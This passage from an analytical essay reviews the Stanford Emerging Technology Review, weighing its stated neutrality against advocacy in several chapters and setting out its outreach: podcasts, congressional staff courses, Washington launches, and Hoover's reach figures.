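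The contributors follow the rule against recommendations most closely on questions that divide the public or the two parties. On whether technology companies should have to give the police access to encrypted messages, the editors present the argument that access would help catch criminals and the argument that it would weaken everyone's security, without taking a side. On export controls for AI, the contributors describe a choice between holding back competitors, speeding up innovation at home, or attempting both. In the semiconductor takeaways, they judge that restrictions on China help constrain it in the short term but will probably make it less vulnerable to Western pressure later. Officials can use this forecast to argue for or against the restrictions.

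These passages show little of Rice's preference for light regulation. The contributors to the AI chapter neither praise nor attack the European Union's much heavier approach, and the editors warn in Chapter 11 that risks can grow if governments don't address them as a technology spreads. The co-chairs come closest to Rice's position when they worry in the foreword that well-intended policies may end up "dampening America's innovation leadership".

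The co-chairs come closest to openly breaking the rule in that foreword. Two of the three observations that they say guide their work are claims about what the country needs. One is that American leadership in innovation matters, and the other is that the role of universities is essential and at risk. To support the second claim, they write that there is "no plan B" and argue that only the federal government can make large, risky investments in basic science, that Congress abandoned the increases it had planned in 2022, and that current budget proposals would cut the main research agencies further.

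Much of this is well founded, but the co-chairs choose figures that help their case, as an advocate would. They measure the fall in federal research spending from 1964, close to the peak of the Apollo programme, when spending was unusually high. Their chart shows China overtaking the United States in basic research by the end of the decade, assuming each country's spending keeps changing as it did between 2012 and 2024.

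The contributors are blunter in the biotechnology takeaways, where they write that the United States is "still not executing well" on its strategies for the field, has relied too heavily on private investors, and risks losing its "biotechnology sovereignty" without "swift and ambitious actions". Later in the chapter, they suggest that turning biology into a general-purpose technology might take $100 billion of research over twenty years, and note that nobody is coordinating such an effort. They do not explicitly tell Congress to spend the money, but they clearly imply that it should.

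In Chapter 11 the editors make explicit recommendations. They write that the United States "urgently needs" to improve science education, give skilled immigrants better ways to stay, and invest more in people. They compare broad limits on work with foreign scientists to using a "meat axe" where a scalpel would do, and call for reform of the rules that discourage such work.

The report does not name a bill to pass or a number of visas to issue, so the co-chairs have kept their narrower promise to avoid specific recommendations, but these passages are inconsistent with their broader promise of "informing, not advocating". Members may advocate as individuals, but the co-chairs apply the rule to the collective report, which includes these passages.

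The editors give a more revealing defence in Chapter 11, where they describe the problems with research policy as "widely recognized among the research community" and apparent in their interviews with Stanford faculty. A recommendation can look like a fact when nearly everyone interviewed agrees with it. The editors were careful about encryption because they knew that people disagreed about it. On research funding and immigration, they interviewed professors who depend on both. If they had also interviewed a few people who would spend the money differently, they would have seen where the report stopped informing and started recommending.

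## How the Review reaches policymakers and what is known of its effect

John Hennessy, the former Stanford president who sits on the Advisory Board, warned the Review's leaders that an annual report would not be enough to keep policymakers up to date. Axios reported his warning in December 2023, along with the leaders' plan for further reports, podcasts and events in Washington. A month earlier, the Stanford School of Engineering had already promised in-depth reports on the ten fields, briefings in California and Washington, and multimedia products.

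Hennessy was right, since parts of the 2026 chapter on artificial intelligence went out of date within months. The Review has done more to solve this problem by bringing scientists and officials together in person than by publishing between editions.

### Essays, videos and a podcast

The Hoover Institution's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) described a continuing series of "deeper dive" essays on single technologies. The news list on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Simone D'Amico* page shows five pieces of this kind published between May and September 2026, each by the Faculty Council member for the field. They cover materials science, neuroscience, semiconductors, quantum technologies and cryptography, but not artificial intelligence, the field in which readers most needed an update.

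The Review has also made short videos for the "informed public". The Hoover Institution (2025) introduced the first two, on synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, in a newsletter. In its summary of the AI video, Hoover mentions lost jobs and deepfakes, then tells policymakers to make sure that regulation doesn't delay the benefits of AI. This advice is closer to Rice's view than anything in the report's chapter on AI.

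The Review produced the podcast, *The Interconnect*, with the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank that publishes *Foreign Affairs*. Martin Giles, the Review's managing editor, hosted it. Each episode was to pair an academic from the Review with a CFR member or expert, according to CFR's *CFR and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review Launch New Podcast Series*. In the first episode, on 13 February 2025, Mark Horowitz and CFR's technologist-in-residence spent half an hour discussing computer chips and what American policy should prioritise. Allison Okamura later discussed robots with Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI.

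New podcast episodes were due every other week. The latest episode listed in The Interconnect (2025) is dated 10 April 2025 and features Amy Zegart, Herbert Lin and two CFR experts. That schedule allows for five episodes by then, so the sixth item in the directory MyPodcastData is probably the trailer. Hoover called the podcast a limited series, so the partners may have ended it as planned. But a two-month podcast could do little to keep officials up to date from year to year.

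### Briefings and courses for congressional staff

The co-chairs write in the foreword to the Review's 2026 edition that its experts had spent the past year briefing senior people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies. They also mention roundtables for chief executives, journalists, state and local leaders, and European officials. They do not say how many briefings there were or what the officials wanted to know.

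Congressional staff advise members and do much of the work on legislation. The Hoover Institution and the School of Engineering offer them a one-day Congressional Fellowship at Stanford, which the Review's website first advertised in March 2024. Applicants write up to 500 words about their interest. Participants receive flights to San Francisco, local transport and meals. They spend the day in lectures and laboratories and hear a keynote from Rice and Widom.

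Only permanent staff can apply, which makes sense if the aim is to build knowledge that stays in Congress. The programme also covers America's lead in innovation and the risks to universities, so staff hear the co-chairs' case for university research as well as an explanation of the science.

Hoover's biotechnology programme, which Drew Endy leads, has run two longer courses. The first took place on 2 and 3 October, probably in 2024. According to the Hoover Institution, twenty staff attended and toured five synthetic biology laboratories. One came from the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for all members of Congress, so teaching one of its analysts could spread knowledge further than teaching an assistant in one member's office.

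The second course, on 19 and 20 February 2026, also had twenty participants, and the Hoover Institution counted 33 speakers besides Endy from industry, universities and government. The House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), which the House requires when an outside body pays for staff travel, contains the full timetable. On the first morning, staff had a half-hour session on the basics of biology, then heard Endy speak on biology as a "strategic domain" and Rice on national security. They later visited a laboratory that studies fungi and a company that uses biology to make ingredients for medicines. The speakers included executives from Google and Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA.

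Two sessions on the last afternoon dealt directly with policy, including one titled "Strategic Frameworks for Winning the Biotechnology Competition". Endy's programme is separate from the Review and has no commitment to avoid recommendations, but the co-chairs count biotechnology boot camps among the Review's activities.

The disclosure names eight House participants, ranging from a legislative aide to a chief of staff. Six worked for Democratic members, one for a Republican member, and one for the select committee on China. Hoover also invited staff from two other Republican offices, but they are not on the final list. The other twelve participants may have made the whole group more balanced.

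HAI runs the equivalent course on artificial intelligence, a boot camp for congressional staff. The 2026 camp ran from 10 to 12 August, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Fei-Fei Li was one of its conveners. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, counted 13 Democratic and 11 Republican staffers at the first camp in 2022, and reported that aides to House Speaker Mike Johnson attended a later one. The camp began before the Review's first report and would probably exist without the Review, although the co-chairs list AI boot camps among the programmes the Review has organised or joined.

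### The Washington launches

The Review has presented each edition in Washington with one Republican and one Democratic senator. The first launch was at Hoover's Washington office on 25 January 2024, with Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Widom asked how many in the audience fully understood how a large language model works, and one person, apparently Li, indicated that they did.

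Young predicted that the report would be "indispensable" to debates about technology policy. Warner was grateful for it but unsure about its format, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript. Years earlier, he had asked the CIA, the Commerce Department and two other offices for their lists of key technologies, and each had given him a different one. He still could not decide whether such a list was "focusing" or "limiting", because a slow-moving government might keep using it after a breakthrough had made it obsolete.

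This is a good objection to any report on ten chosen fields. The co-chairs can reply that they revise their list, as when they added quantum technologies, but they do so only when a new edition comes out.

When Zegart asked Warner for more "homework", he said he wanted to learn about biotechnology. He also wanted a group of universities, not only Stanford, to give policymakers ongoing help. Hoover's biotechnology courses fit the first request, though he may not have prompted them, but the Review still offers a view from only one university.

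The next day, the Commerce Department joined Hoover and the School of Engineering for an event at JPMorgan Chase in Washington. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, appeared with Rice, Li and the chair of the government's AI advisory committee. The Review's website lists three outside news stories from around that date. All three are about the government's plans for AI, such as making cloud companies report foreign customers, so reporters were apparently more interested in Raimondo than in the report.

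Young returned on 25 February 2025 to host the second launch with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Rice, Zegart, Li, Lin, Horowitz and Okamura spoke. The transcript (Hoover Institution, 2025) includes two good examples of how the Review can help a lay audience. One guest asked why electric cars could not recharge themselves as they drove. Horowitz explained that braking recovers some energy, but that losses rule out a perpetual motion machine. Another guest believed that Google had a quantum computer with 1,000 qubits, its basic units. Horowitz said Google's chips had about 100 and explained that the number of qubits means little if the operations on them produce too many errors.

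Zegart told the audience that the Review's only "ask" was "How can we help?" But she ended the session by saying that Congress could secure national computing power to keep America ahead in science. The report's editors avoid giving advice more consistently than the speakers at these events do.

During the same visit, the contributors met members of Congress and officials at the State Department and the White House, including staff of the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. They also briefed the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to the Hoover Institution (2025). Four of them spoke at a CFR event on 26 February.

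Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, joined the third launch in the US Capitol on 28 January 2026. Rice said the report was "not about policy recommendations", but Steven Koonin, who leads the energy chapter, argued on the panel for a big role for nuclear power and called the climate threat "nowhere near existential" (Hoover Institution, 2026).

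At the same event, Widom said that about a third of officials' questions had concerned AI when she began discussing the project in Washington two years earlier. "Now it seems to be 95% AI", she said. Her figure was an impression, but it suggests that officials are far more interested in AI than in the subjects of the other nine chapters. Widom urged the audience to read about biotechnology, which she thought raised important questions about what research people should and should not do. She may well be right that officials are neglecting the other fields, in which case the Review has not yet persuaded them to look beyond AI.

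### Hoover's figures for the 2025 edition

The Hoover Institution's 2025 annual report lists six figures under the heading "Reach and Impact". It labels each figure but does not define the labels, so the last column of the table is based on their usual meanings.

| Figure | Hoover's label | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| 535 | Distributed to members of Congress | Copies sent, one for each senator and representative |
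| 33 | Policymaker engagements | Meetings, briefings and similar events |
| 15,000 | Report digital downloads | Times anyone downloaded the report |
| 502,000 | Online essay/report views | Times anyone opened the report or an essay online |
| 3.4 million | Videocast/podcast views | Times anyone played a programme |
| 8.3 million | Social content impressions | Times a post appeared on someone's screen |

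Hoover sent 535 copies of the report, one to each member of Congress, whether or not they wanted it. A member may have read it, passed it to an aide or discarded it. The 8.3 million impressions are even weaker evidence of readership, because one person can account for many of them by scrolling past the same post repeatedly.

The 15,000 downloads are better evidence of interest, since people choose to download a report, but many of the downloaders were probably not officials. The Hoover Institution offered the 2025 edition to its supporters by email and described it as written for "citizens, policymakers, and business leaders". Hoover does not say how many downloads came from each group.

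The 33 engagements are the smallest of the six figures, but they matter most for a project that aims to educate decision makers. An engagement could be a long briefing for a roomful of intelligence officials or a short meeting with one senator, and Hoover does not say which was more common. None of the figures measures whether anyone learned anything or decided differently as a result.

Hoover nevertheless states in a photo caption in the annual report that the Review and the TPA "impacted policy" through their contacts with policymakers and the public, but it gives no example there of a bill, rule or budget that changed. In a 2026 letter to donors, Rice wrote that the Review was helping policymakers understand the strategic implications of new technologies, but she gave no example either.

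### Readers and reception

Young is the best-documented reader in Congress. At the 2025 launch, where he was a host, he said he had "consistently read it since its first publication", which at that point meant two editions. He had been working on technology policy for years, and he helped write the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded American chip manufacturing, before the Review existed. The report may have given him better information, but it did not create his interest in the subject or his support for research funding.

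Comments from congressional staff are also favourable, but Hoover selected them. One participant in the 2026 biotechnology course called it "substantive, practical", and another recommended it to anyone who wanted a comprehensive view of the field. Hoover named neither. Both praised a course that included laboratory visits and dozens of speakers, so their comments are weak evidence about the report.

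Outside coverage has mostly described the Review without judging it. Axios explained the project and reported on demonstrations at Stanford, including a cooking robot controlled by a person's brainwaves. The Stanford Daily noted that the Review was joining an already active field of think tanks and technology policy programmes. In June 2025, Discoveries in Health Policy's *Brief Blog* (2025) announced the new 191-page edition, linked to it and quoted the Review's own description. These notices helped people find the report, but their writers did not check its science or ask officials whether they had used it.

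Stronger evidence would come from documents that officials write for their own purposes. A citation in a committee report or agency plan would show that someone had found a chapter useful, though not that it had changed their mind. Hoover could also test the staff who take its courses, before and after, and ask them a year later what they had used. Each biotechnology course has only twenty people, so this would be cheap.
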